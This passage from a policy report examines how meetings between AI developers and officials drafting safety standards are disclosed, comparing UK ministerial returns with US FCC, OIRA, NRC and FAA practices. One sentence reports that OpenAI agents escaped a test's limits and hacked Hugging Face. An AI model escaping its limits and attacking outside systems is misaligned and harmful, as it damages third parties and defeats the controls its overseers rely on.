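Ministers don't have to report emails, WhatsApp messages or impromptu phone calls from lobbyists. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that Palantir had used WhatsApp to lobby Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, to consider applying its software to family doctors' records. The exchange became public because a non-profit requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026). Computing's *Palantir directly lobbied government minister to use its software* describes an earlier letter from the company to Tom Pursglove, a minister in the previous government, with a note attached on how it could help detect benefits fraud. The letter also became public through a freedom of information request.

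A request can recover only records that still exist. Wingate reports that when MPs forced the release of papers on Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, the papers included few messages from Starmer because he used WhatsApp's auto-delete function. A duty to publish messages would therefore need a duty to keep them.

A rule that defines contacts by the technology used can also produce odd results. In Scotland, which has its own lobbying law, lobbyists must declare a video call but not the same call with the camera off. The UK government's test is looser but has a similar gap. The phone call from David Sacks that reportedly changed President Trump's mind about his executive order would probably not have appeared in a British return, because nobody had arranged it as an official meeting. Defining a contact as any exchange about what the draft should contain avoids the problem.

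### Officials below the threshold: the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests frontier models, so its staff deal with developers more closely than most officials do. In 2025 the government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which mention cooperation with the Institute. The memoranda set out what the two sides hope to do together, but do not record who met or what anyone asked for.

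The general rules for senior officials determine which Institute staff must have their meetings listed in a return. A director general would qualify. A director would qualify by running a major project or holding a finance or commercial post, but not by leading work on model testing. Researchers and policy staff at lower grades would not qualify. The duty covers only officials based in the United Kingdom, which exempts anyone posted to the San Francisco office that the Institute announced in 2024. The Institute may publish more than the rules require.

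In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In her letter, Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, what discussions the government had held with frontier developers about preventing systems from bypassing safety controls, and whether the developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The quarterly returns could give Parliament only part of the answer, because they would list the minister's meetings but not those of the specialists who assess the safeguards.

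The conversations may matter more now than they will later, because Britain is still deciding what kind of rules it wants. In a letter to another committee that month, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A developer can influence that choice before there is any draft to mark up.

### Two counts of who gets heard

The campaign group Transparency International UK searched official data for AI-related meetings since 2012 and found 42 in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. These counts include meetings with Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament as well as UK ministers. They omit meetings with special advisers, and none of Chandra's 16 meetings is included.

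The growth is too large to be an accident of record-keeping, although some of it could come from departments describing their meetings better. Some must come from talks about schools, health and energy, where AI came up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but would not have before. The total includes organisations of every kind, so it does not show how much the developers' share has grown.

The Scottish records give more detail on what lobbyists wanted. In 63% of the 103 AI-related contacts in Scotland since 2022, lobbyists argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it, and in 9% they discussed its risks. British returns rarely contain enough detail to sort meetings this way.

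An alternative is to count meetings by company. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft from July to December 2024. This method does not depend on how a department worded a meeting's purpose, but it may include meetings that had nothing to do with AI.

Spotlight on Corruption studied one policy, AI growth zones, which are areas where the government wants large data centres. Over 12 months it sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies about the period from July 2024 to June 2026. Ministers, permanent secretaries and directors general who worked on the policy had met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. The few meetings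 with civil society took place days before the launch, too late to affect the policy.

These figures count organisations rather than meetings, and officials met some of the businesses several times. Transparency International UK cites the same research as finding that 79% of the organisations were businesses. If the two figures come from the same count, there were about 173 organisations, of which some 34 were neither businesses nor community groups. The published summaries do not identify them. Businesses have also dominated government meetings outside AI. Spotlight on Corruption found that corporations accounted for 92% of the Department for Business and Trade's meetings under the last Conservative government.

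The government replied that it meets companies to make sure data centres benefit the places that host them. It said that local planning usually deals with community benefits and that it welcomes environmental groups' views. Spotlight on Corruption believes that many more business meetings went unrecorded because a special adviser, Jade Leung, led the policy.

Both counts concern AI policy in a broad sense, though the second covers only data centres, and neither separates out safety standards. They support the claim that businesses have much better access than campaigners when ministers discuss AI. It is unknown whether the same is true of the officials who would draft a testing requirement.

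### What the 2026 review would change

The rules for meetings have not changed in substance since the start of 2025, but reforms have been proposed. In March 2026 Starmer asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the ethics watchdog set up the previous October, to review lobbying and access to government. It reported on 9 July. The table compares the present duties with the Commission's main proposals, as described in Allott's *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) and Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026).

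| Person in government | Published now | Under the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Official meetings, quarterly | Monthly returns, with WhatsApp messages and informal meetings added |
| Permanent secretary or director general | Official meetings, quarterly | The same additions |
| Director | Official meetings, for a few posts only | Lobbyists register their contacts with every director |
| Special adviser | Gifts, hospitality and senior media meetings | All meetings |
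| Deputy director or below | No meetings | No change |

All lobbyists, including in-house ones, would have to join a new register, and the government would refuse lobbying meetings with unregistered organisations. The commission suggested raising the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000. Departments would submit returns every month and the government would publish them within two months, which would cut the longest lag from six months to about three. That would still have been too slow for the American framework's 60 days.

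A wider register requires an act of Parliament. Spotlight on Corruption points out that the government doesn't need one to publish returns monthly or to disclose special advisers' meetings and informal messages, so it could start at any time. It had not done so by 22 October, when Doug Chalmers, the chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission, wrote in the commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that momentum had slowed. By then Starmer had left office and the proposals were with his successor.

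### Rank or role

The proposals would lower the threshold, but it would still depend mainly on rank. Rank is easy to apply because an organisation chart shows who must publish, and nobody has to judge who is influential. It also prevents an official from escaping the duty by claiming to have played a minor part. But a safety standard is technical, and a deputy director or an engineer may settle the wording of a test long before a director general reads it. A developer that wants a definition changed therefore has good reason to talk to the deputy director or engineer first.

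A disclosure threshold based on role rather than grade would cover anyone who drafts the text or negotiates it with outsiders. Britain already uses one in a single case. A director in charge of a major project has to publish meetings, while a director of the same grade who makes policy does not. This is probably because companies have a lot to gain from access to whoever runs a large project, but they have just as much to gain from access to whoever writes the rules for their products.

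Gibraltar has gone further and put the duty on institutions. A law it passed in November 2026 requires public bodies to publish records of official meetings, including who attended and in what capacity, the decisions taken and the actions assigned, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle's *Conflicts of interest legislation passed by Govt majority*. The law allows exemptions and redactions in the public interest. The opposition complained that half of the law's sections only give powers to make further rules or guidance, so it is too early to treat the law as a model.

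The British government has not made a full case for keeping the duty narrow. In July 2026, when the House of Lords debated a bill to bring in-house lobbyists onto the register, the minister, Baroness Anderson, agreed that there was "unfinished business" but refused to commit before the commission had reported. The Conservative opposition made a fuller argument. Nation.Cymru's *Proposed law would shine 'sunlight' on UK Government lobbying* reports that Baroness Finn warned the bill could cover "almost all persons communicating with ministers", burden businesses and discourage companies and charities from speaking to government.

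Finn's objection is somewhat persuasive against a universal register, especially for a charity with three employees. It is much weaker against wider returns, because officials fill those in and the charity has nothing to file. When the Cabinet Office complained that answering about Chandra's meetings would take too many resources, it was referring to a search through old records. Keeping a log as the meetings happen takes fewer resources, and the Cabinet Office already recommends it for ministers.

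The better argument for a narrow duty is that specialists at the AI Security Institute may talk to developers every day, and having to log each call would bury the important contacts and could make both sides more guarded. A role test answers most of this argument if it applies only to exchanges about the content of one text. When work begins, the department could list the drafting team, identifying junior staff by post rather than by name, and later add anyone else who discusses the wording with outsiders.

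Rules that covered people only by their role in drafting would miss those who influence a text without belonging to the team, such as a prime minister's adviser who passes on a company's objection. The rules should therefore continue to cover ministers, directors general and special advisers by position, and add the drafting team by role. For a single standard, that might mean a few dozen people. The government could make the change without new legislation because the returns are based on the Ministerial Code and Cabinet Office guidance.

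## What to record and how fast to publish: US rulemaking

A British return gives a name, a date and a few words. Some American agencies have required far more since the late 1970s, though mainly when writing binding rules. At the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies, lobbyists must write up their arguments within two working days of a meeting. The White House office that reviews regulations records less about each meeting, but its log goes back far enough for researchers to count who attends and check whether rules change afterwards.

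### The FCC's memo

The FCC allows private lobbying in most of its rulemaking as long as the lobbyist writes a record afterwards, a procedure it calls "permit but disclose". The current rule is in *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The lobbyist's memo must list everyone who took part and summarise all the data and arguments presented. A list of topics is not enough, and the summary must generally be longer than one or two sentences. A lobbyist who only repeats earlier written comments may cite the page or paragraph where they appear instead of summarising them. Any document shown to staff must also go into the file, even if the lobbyist takes it back after the meeting.

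Visitors to the FCC must file the memo by the end of the second business day after the meeting. The FCC should list new filings in a public notice at least twice a week.

Lobbyists may describe their own meetings inaccurately or incompletely, so the FCC makes them send a copy of their description to each official who attended, and staff can ask for corrections. Since 2011, the FCC's enforcement bureau has also been able to fine offenders. However, the rule requires lobbyists to report the data and arguments they presented, but does not expressly require them to report the officials' replies, which may reveal more about how a draft is likely to change.

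The FCC usually publishes its agenda seven days before a vote. From the next day until the decision is released, outsiders may not contact decision-makers about anything on the agenda. The main exception is for presentations that officials request or approve in advance. The memo on such a presentation is due the same day, and opponents have until the end of the next business day to reply. Media Access Project, an advocacy group, complained that contacts during this quiet period had become increasingly common and wanted the FCC to stop lobbyists from soliciting invitations. The FCC refused because important questions can come up late.

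The FCC explained that choice, and the rest of the present system, in *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011). Before then, visitors had to file a memo only if they said something new. Congress's audit office looked at hundreds of filings in four rulemakings and found that most appeared to comply. But one filing didn't say which organisation the visitor represented, and another relied on a research report without attaching it. AT&T argued that summarising old arguments was repetitive and burdensome. The FCC replied that most lobbyists already filed at least a token notice, and that nobody could know how many were breaking the rule when so many meetings left no record. It rejected a proposal by consumer groups to record every meeting and post the audio, calling it impractical.

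Some of the rule's limits are important for AI. eCFR's *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings* excludes contacts that involve classified information or a military or foreign affairs function. The ordinary duty to disclose also starts only when the FCC publishes a proposed rule or, if it adopts a policy statement without proposing it first, when it releases the finished statement. The 2026 frontier AI framework never had a public proposal, so the strictest of these American rules would have required no memos during the drafting if applied word for word.

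### Home Box Office v. FCC and Sierra Club v. Costle

The FCC wrote its rules on disclosing private contacts after losing *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). In the early 1970s the agency was deciding which films and sports cable companies could sell to subscribers, and television broadcasters wanted tight limits. During the case, the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the agency to list its private contacts. The list ran to more than 60 pages and named almost every party to the case, including the critic who had complained about the contacts, but the judges still could not work out from it what people had said.

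Between the end of oral argument in October 1974 and the decision in March 1975, broadcasters met FCC staff about 18 times and cable companies nine times. Film and sports interests had five meetings each, and the public-interest groups in the case had none. According to a brief the court quoted, the agency's tentative decision leaked after each closed meeting, and lobbyists then rushed in to change it.

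The court said it could not draw firm conclusions about the effect on the rules. It was more troubled by a note saying that broadcasters had privately described the regulation they "could live with". If the broadcasters had left their real position out of their public comments, and the FCC had relied on what they said privately, then the public debate had been a sham and judges reviewing the public file would be reading a fictional account of the decision.

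The court therefore held that officials should refuse private discussions once they have published a proposal. If such discussions happen anyway, officials must immediately put a summary in the public file so that others can respond. Officials generally don't need to record discussions held before the proposal, unless they base the rule on what they heard.

That doctrine did not last long as a general rule. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges to stop adding procedures that Congress had not required. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about limits on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants, the D.C. Circuit declined to extend its 1977 ruling. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, had objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) contacts after the comment period closed, including meetings with the coal industry, a senator and the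 president.

The judges upheld the EPA's procedure, reasoning that unelected officials get part of their legitimacy from being open to the people they regulate, and that informal contacts bring in information and support. The EPA had to record only conversations "of central relevance" to the rule, and could decide which ones qualified. It didn't have to record a White House meeting that the president attended, because it didn't base the rule on any data from that meeting. The court acknowledged that presidential pressure might change the result in a way judges could never detect.

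Its main reassurance was that the Clean Air Act bars the EPA from relying on data outside the public file. That safeguard works for a rule with a public file and a court that can review it. A voluntary framework has neither, so the argument for leaving meetings unrecorded is much weaker.

The case also shows timely disclosure. The EPA told EDF in advance about a meeting on 5 April 1979, where the coal industry presented new data on how the limits would affect coal reserves. EDF questioned the industry's assumptions at the meeting, and 14 days later sent a detailed memo calling the industry's claims false. The final rule came out on 1 June. It was not the rule EDF wanted, but officials had EDF's rebuttal before they decided.

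### What the Administrative Conference recommends

Courts had largely left agencies and Congress to decide how to handle conversations with outside parties about rules, so practice varied. In 2014, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that each agency adopt a written policy. Once a rule has been proposed, the agency should publish who took part in each conversation, planned or not, when and where it happened, and what they said. Either side may write the summary, but the agency remains responsible for it. Questions about a rule's progress are exempt.

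ACUS also recommends that officials consider a public meeting if they can't meet everyone who asks. If they want to rely on significant new information that arrives after comments close, they should disclose it and consider reopening the comment period. ACUS tells agencies to set deadlines for disclosure but doesn't suggest a number of days, though that number determines whether anyone can respond in time.

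ACUS opposes restrictions on contacts before a proposal but lets agencies disclose those contacts later. It cites a 1995 memorandum in which the Clinton administration, to encourage early conversations, told agencies to scrap rules that restricted them. Agencies could keep rules that required only a record of a meeting's time, place, purpose and participants.

### The White House review log

Before issuing an important rule, a federal agency must usually submit it for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit in the White House budget office. President Reagan set up the review in 1981, and critics soon complained that businesses were using it to lobby off the record. President Clinton responded with Executive Order 12866, published in the Federal Register as *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993). The order requires OIRA to keep a public log of its contacts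 with outsiders about rules under review.

For each meeting, OIRA discloses the subject, the date, the participants and any papers the visitors hand out. The log has been online since 2001. The order also covers phone calls, but the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, reviewed the published records and concluded that the office did not seem to follow its own disclosure policy.

Anyone can ask OIRA for a meeting. Its *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings* describes 30-minute calls in which officials stay in "listening mode" and do not share the draft. Visitors can upload papers until 24 hours after the meeting. OIRA publishes names, affiliations and papers but no summary of the conversation, so there is no public record of what visitors argued if they bring no papers. SEJ's *Enviros File FOIA Suit Seeking Details About White House EPA Meetings* reports that the Environmental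 Integrity Project, a non-profit, had to sue for details of 65 meetings, 51 of them with industry, about four EPA rules.

The order also requires the agency, after publishing a rule, to identify the substantive changes made since it sent the draft to OIRA, and which of them OIRA suggested. This could be more useful than the log because it would tie an edit to an office, though not to a lobbyist. In *OMB Violates President's Executive Order on Transparency in Rulemaking*, POGO accuses OMB of reading such duties too narrowly and points out that the order makes no exception for "informal" review. ProPublica found that OIRA routinely declined to release the changes it had proposed.

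The log covers regulations under review, so it would not ordinarily include a voluntary AI framework. It also covers only one part of the White House. IANS's *White House tightens lobbyist meeting rules* (2026) reports that a new White House policy in November 2026 made staff get legal approval before meeting registered lobbyists on the premises. Legal approval does not make a meeting public, and a rule that applies only on the premises or only to registered lobbyists is easy to avoid. In *K Street’s big eyeroll to Stephen Miller*, lobbyists told Barnes and Gangitano that they expected to meet staff in clubs and restaurants instead. One recalled that under President Obama, who published White House visitor logs, the meetings moved to a coffee shop across the street.

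### The Dodd-Frank logs

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the financial crisis, left financial regulators with hundreds of rules to write. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and several other agencies chose to publish logs of their meetings with outsiders about those rules. Some logs gave little more than names and topics, while the Federal Reserve also posted short summaries.

They are a useful precedent for AI because the agencies tied disclosure to one body of work and began before proposing most of the rules. An agency writing a frontier AI standard could do the same without first changing how it records every other meeting.

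The Securities and Exchange Commission now has a similar page for cryptocurrency policy, *Crypto Task Force Meetings*, which links each entry to an agenda and any papers the visitors supplied. The page lists meetings that outsiders requested through an online form, so it might omit meetings that officials initiate, like the briefings on the AI framework.

In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec used the Dodd-Frank meeting logs to study the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. Before regulators published their proposal, banks, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for about 93% of the meetings. Public-interest groups, unions, researchers and everyone else accounted for the remaining 7%.

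By contrast, regulators received more than 8,000 written comments at that stage, and over 90% of them were copies of a form letter supporting a strong rule. Someone who read only the comment file would have thought the public dominated the process. Krawiec's counts measure access and don't show how much the meetings changed the rule, but without the logs nobody outside the agencies could have seen the imbalance.

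### Who gets in, and whether the text changes

The largest count of OIRA meetings comes from a 2011 study by Rena Steinzor and two colleagues, working with the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours stronger regulation. They counted 6,194 OIRA reviews and 1,080 meetings with outsiders from October 2001 to June 2011. Industry representatives made 3,763 appearances at those meetings (65%) and public-interest representatives made 708 (12%). Officials from other levels of government and others made up the rest.

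OIRA defended itself by saying that it met everyone who asked. If so, the imbalance came mostly from who had the staff and money to ask, and could have arisen without officials favouring anyone. Agreeing to every request therefore doesn't guarantee balanced advice, but a log can show officials, while they are still drafting, that they have heard mainly from one side and should invite others.

About 43% of the meetings took place before the public had seen the agency's proposal. The FCC's rule would have left meetings at that stage unrecorded. OIRA logged them because its duty to record meetings starts when an agency submits a draft for review.

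The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that rules discussed at meetings were 29% more likely to change than other rules. Of the reviews that involved lobbying, 12% lasted longer than the 120 days the order allows. A delay can be as valuable to a company as an edit, but comparing drafts would not reveal it.

The 29% figure does not show that lobbying caused the changes, because lobbyists don't choose rules at random. They target expensive rules, which get closer scrutiny from the White House anyway. In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), about 47% of the rules that attracted lobbying were "economically significant", meaning that they needed a formal cost-benefit analysis, compared with about 18% of all the rules studied.

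Haeder and Yackee tried to deal with the problem. They used software to compare agencies' submitted drafts with the published text of more than 1,500 final rules that OIRA had reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Earlier researchers had relied on OIRA's own label, "changed" or "not changed", which doesn't distinguish a new comma from a new requirement. Haeder and Yackee's software ignored punctuation, formatting and reordering. Their statistical model first estimated which rules attract lobbying, and then whether lobbied rules changed more than expected after accounting for that selection.

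They found that lobbying was associated with more change. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but they found no such effect when only public-interest groups did. They attribute this to OIRA treating lobbying as a sign of political trouble ahead and finding it easier to act when all the visitors want the same thing.

This is much better evidence than the raw percentages. The comparison begins after the agency has considered the public comments and finished its draft, so the comments are less likely to explain the edits. But the correction for selection is only as good as the model's assumptions about why groups lobby. A company may ask for a meeting because it has heard that OIRA already dislikes part of a rule. The edit would then follow the meeting even if the meeting had no effect. We also can't tell from the amount of changed text whether the company got the change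 it wanted.

Earlier studies were more cautious about influence. Steven Croley found in 2003 that most rules that drew lobbying changed during review, but he did not conclude that lobbying was the reason. Balla, Deets and Maltzman (2011) found little evidence that lobbying changed rules in general. Congress's audit office examined 11 rules more closely and found that in seven of them, at least some of OIRA's recommendations resembled what outsiders had asked for, but it did not conclude that the outsiders had caused them. Matching requests to edits is still the more promising method, and it requires records of what people asked for.

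### One meeting in three formats

Suppose that on Tuesday 9 June 2026 a fictional developer, Larkfield AI, met the officials drafting a testing standard. Their draft required a company to repeat its safety tests after every update to a model. Larkfield wanted to exempt small updates. A one-line diary entry would read:

> 9 June 2026. Larkfield AI. Testing of advanced models.

An advocacy group could use the entry to ask for a meeting of its own, but it would have to guess what to talk about. A log like OIRA's gives more:

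> 9 June 2026. Subject: draft testing standard. For Larkfield AI: its head of policy and its head of model testing (both named). For the government: three officials (named, with their offices). Document: "Retesting after updates", six slides.

How much this helps depends on the slides. If they contain the whole argument, the log is nearly as good as a memo. If the company brings no slides and makes its case aloud, the log says little more than the diary. Companies would soon notice the difference. A memo that meets the FCC's standard closes that gap:

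> Larkfield AI asked the officials to require new safety tests only when an update uses more than 10% of the computing power that went into training the original model. It said it had retested 14 smaller updates in the past year and that the results changed in two cases. A full round of tests takes the company five weeks. It gave the officials six slides and a page of replacement wording, which are attached with one slide blacked out. Larkfield has asked the agency to keep that slide confidential because it describes a weakness in a current model. The two Larkfield employees and three officials present are all named.

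With these details, a critic could argue that two changed results out of 14 may be too many to ignore if either change concerned a dangerous capability. A rival developer could report whether its own tests also take five weeks, and officials could compare the proposed wording with the final text. The file would also need a short note of the officials' reasons to show whether Larkfield caused an edit.

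The memo would take a little longer to write than the log entry. Larkfield, which has already prepared its case, would do most of the work, and the officials would only need to check it.

### Publication lag and the 60-day window

To be useful during the American framework's drafting window, which ran from 2 June to 1 August 2026, a record had to appear early enough to leave time for a reply before the window closed. The last day on which a contact could still get an answer was the closing date minus the publication lag and the reply time.

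As a benchmark, the table allows 14 days for a reply, the time EDF took to write its memo in 1979. A small group might need longer. The table also applies each lag to two reported contacts: the White House briefing for three developers on 19 May, and the edits that companies sent back in late July (assumed to be 27 July).

| Publication lag | Last contact published by 1 August | Last contact with 14 days left to reply | Record of 19 May briefing | Record of 27 July edits |
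|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two working days | 29 July | 15 July | 21 May | 29 July |
| One month | 1 July | 18 June | 19 June | 27 August |
| One quarter | 1 May | 18 April | 19 August | 27 October |
| Six months | 1 February | 18 January | 19 November | 27 January 2027 |

If contacts had been published three or six months after they took place, none from the drafting window would have become public before it closed. At best, quarterly publication would have revealed the 28 April industry meeting on 28 July, four days before the deadline.

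A one-month lag only partly solves the problem. Outsiders would have learned about contacts from roughly the first half of the window before it closed, but they would have had at least two weeks to answer only those from about the first 16 days. They would also have known about the May briefing by 19 June, early enough to ask for one themselves.

Of the lags in the table, only two working days would have made the July edits public in time, with just three days to spare. Under that lag, the record of the May briefing would have appeared on 21 May, the day the president was originally due to sign the order.

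These dates probably make the slower options look better than they are, because lobbying isn't spread evenly over a window. In the FCC's cable case, it increased as the decision approached. Faster publication can't fully solve that problem, since a company can wait until the last afternoon. The FCC's one-week quiet period helps, but it is shorter than the 14 days assumed here for critics to respond. To give every critic 14 days after a two-working-day publication lag, officials would have had to stop taking outside contacts after 15 July, more than two weeks before the deadline, which is a large part of a 60-day project. A shorter quiet period, with quick replies limited to the new points, would take less time out of the project but favour organisations with staff ready to respond.

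Critics would also need to see the draft. People who read an FCC memo can usually compare it with a published proposal. The framework was unpublished, so a group that learned on 29 July that a company had objected to one of its clauses might not have known what the clause said.

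## Meeting disclosure in nuclear, aviation and medicines regulation

The FCC can make lobbyists write up all their arguments because little of what they present is dangerous or secret. Companies meeting nuclear, aviation and medicines regulators may bring a nuclear plant's security plans, the design of an aircraft not yet on sale or results from an unfinished drug trial. Frontier AI developers hold similarly sensitive material, so these regulators' practices are a better guide to what an AI rule could require.

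A company may talk to its regulator about its own product or about a rule for the whole industry. While officials are deciding a formal case about a particular party, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Communication with Parties outside of the Federal Executive Branch* (2022), which also covers aviation, prohibits private communications that could affect the decision. It has no such general ban for ordinary rulemaking.

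In 2026, officials discussed both an AI standard, in their briefings on the voluntary framework, and one company's products, in the June talks about restoring Anthropic's models.

### Nuclear power: open unless the subject is secret

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States and has had a formal policy on open meetings since 1978. It published the current version in March 2021 (NRC, 2021). NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Overview* (2026), the agenda for a March 2026 meeting, still cites that version. Anyone may normally attend a formal meeting that staff plan with outsiders about a substantive regulatory issue. According to NRC's *Public Meeting FAQ*, whether a meeting is open depends mainly on its subject, not on who attends. British returns depend instead on the official's rank.

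The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds about 800 public meetings a year, according to its brochure (NRC, 2024). At an "observation" meeting, the public watches staff talk to a company or group and can then ask questions. At an "information" meeting, staff explain their work and take questions throughout. At a "comment-gathering" meeting, staff ask for views on a particular decision.

Observation meetings are the most useful model for AI because they let the public watch the regulator and company talk. A staff directive issued in July 2021 gives the example of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wanting to discuss a position that staff have set out in a draft letter to plant operators (NRC, 2021). Under the directive, that meeting should be public because it could affect the position the NRC adopts. The directive applies the same reasoning to a company that wants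 to give staff more technical information about its own application. Under this policy, anyone could have watched the White House brief three AI developers on 19 May, unless officials had grounds to close the meeting.

NRC staff normally announce a meeting at least ten days ahead and publish the agenda and the names of participants. The NRC received two public comments on the 2021 revision requesting a month's notice, but it refused because it sometimes needs to meet about urgent matters. Ten days is also much more practical than a month for a standard with a 60-day drafting window.

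The NRC can close a meeting to protect classified information, trade secrets, details of plant security, personal privacy or an investigation. Other grounds are much broader. For example, staff can close a meeting that might reveal "preliminary, pre-decisional, or unverified information". Draft standards are pre-decisional by definition, so an AI agency that copied this wording could close almost any meeting about them.

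The rest of the policy on closed sessions is better suited to copying:

- Staff can close part of a meeting and leave the rest open.
- They normally have to file a notice of a closed meeting ten days ahead, giving the purpose, the outside organisations and the reason for closing it. The notice goes into the agency's document system and need not appear on the public meeting schedule, so readers have to search for it.
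- People with a security clearance and a need to know may attend some sessions that are closed to everyone else. If the secrets belong to a company, the company decides who may hear them.

The third provision could let an advocacy group with cleared staff challenge a developer's claims about a dangerous capability without making the details public.

The NRC's policy is weakest at the top of the agency. Under the directive, senior executives of a nuclear company can make a "drop-in" visit to senior NRC managers without any notice or summary, on the assumption that they will talk only in general terms. The directive doesn't cover the commissioners, who vote on the rules, or the offices that report directly to them, although other laws govern the Commission's formal meetings. British returns are weakest at lower levels. A frontier AI rule could avoid both gaps by requiring a log of leaders'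 meetings and opening the drafting team's meetings to the public.

The NRC also publishes meeting summaries. The 2007 version of its directive required them within 30 working days, but the current version sets no deadline. A summary can be published quickly and still reveal little. On 26 February 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a meeting for 12 March about a presidential order to rewrite its regulations. More than 1,000 people joined online and about 50 came in person. *Summary of the March 12, 2026, Public Meeting on Executive Order 14300* (Ralph, 2026) came out 12 days after the meeting. It notes that participants "asked questions or offered comments related to the independence of the NRC", and that the agency restated its authority and process. It doesn't attribute any comment to a named person or organisation. This does little harm when anyone could have listened, but a similar summary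 of a closed meeting would be almost useless.

### Nuclear rules written outside the open meetings

Open meetings at the NRC matter less if other parts of government help decide what its rules say. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send significant rules to OIRA for White House review. Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that NRC draft rules now become public only once the NRC and OIRA agree on them. If they can't agree, the president decides. Steve Burns, a former NRC chair, said the change had "led to less transparency". The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it was still under White House review in February 2026.

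The review has also given one reactor operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an early look at the drafts. *White House offers TVA an early look at nuclear rules* (Camacho, 2026) reports that TVA, a federally owned utility with seven reactors, is commenting on early drafts through the closed review. Under the NRC's meeting policy, a federal agency counts as an outsider on matters where the NRC regulates it, but TVA takes part in the White House review as a member of the government. The NRC's definition is better for AI, because a public body that will have to follow a standard has a stake in it, just as a company does.

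The Department of Energy went further with the reactors it oversees itself. It rewrote its safety rules without publishing them and shared copies with companies, according to an NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public (2026). The department said that sharing early copies was part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety, and that it expected to publish the rules later in the year. But the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on the cover and were not marked as drafts. As with the AI framework, the regulated companies saw the text before the public did. The NRC's long practice of openness did not prevent this because it applied only to the NRC.

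The NRC has continued to hold meetings on the overhaul of its rules. In a July 2026 letter to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, NRC chairman Nieh (2026) said the Commission had dropped a planned public meeting on the rules as a whole. Staff would instead hold a public meeting on each rule, which he said would encourage more thorough discussion. Separate meetings may well do that for each rule, but they leave outsiders without a public session at which the commissioners explain how the rules fit together.

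Two rules from November 2026 reduce outside scrutiny further. One narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of safety experts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will lose its authority to recommend a new rule and receive a response within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The other rule concerns individual licences. NRC staff will no longer have to provide a hearing file in contested cases, and parties can leave unpublished drafts out of the documents they disclose, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Opponents of a particular reactor will see fewer documents, but the change doesn't affect how the NRC records meetings about general rules.

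### Aviation: industry committees that help write rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often asks a committee of outsiders what a rule should require before its staff write one. The agency uses two kinds of committee, and its choice determines how much the public sees.

The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Rulemaking and Federal Advisory Committees Manual* (2024) compares advisory committees with aviation rulemaking committees. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an advisory committee must give 15 days' notice of meetings, hold them in public, publish its papers and keep minutes that an official certifies within 90 days. An aviation rulemaking committee is exempt from the Act under a separate statute, normally meets in private and doesn't have to keep minutes. The FAA can choose its member organisations without inviting applications, but is supposed to balance their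 viewpoints. If the FAA asks, the committee can propose the wording of a rule.

Members of a rulemaking committee can't show drafts to anyone outside it, even to get feedback from the people they represent. This is harder on a small advocacy group than on a manufacturer, because the group's single representative may need to ask outside experts about a technical clause, while a manufacturer can send a specialist who already knows its position.

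The public eventually sees part of the committee's work. The FAA posts the charter and usually the final report, which must record majority and dissenting views. The manual recommends posting the report within 90 days of receiving it, but the FAA office that sponsored the committee decides when. If the FAA bases a proposed rule on the report, it should discuss the recommendations when it publishes the proposal. If the committee was responding to public comments on an existing proposal, the FAA must let the public comment on the committee's recommendations, normally for at least 30 days.

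Private drafting in aviation therefore usually leads to a public stage where others can object, but the American AI framework had no such stage. An AI agency that drafted a voluntary standard in a closed committee would need to publish the committee's report, including dissents, before settling the text.

The manual describes rulemaking committees as temporary, with charters that typically expire after 24 months. But one on airline training has existed since January 2014, and the FAA (2025) extended it for the third time after it had submitted 72 recommendations. A closed committee that lasts more than a decade is a permanent channel of influence, even if its charter is temporary. The FAA still sets up new committees, and the charter in its *Sport Parachuting, Part 91 Revenue Passenger Carrying, and Living History Flight Experience* (2026) took effect in April.

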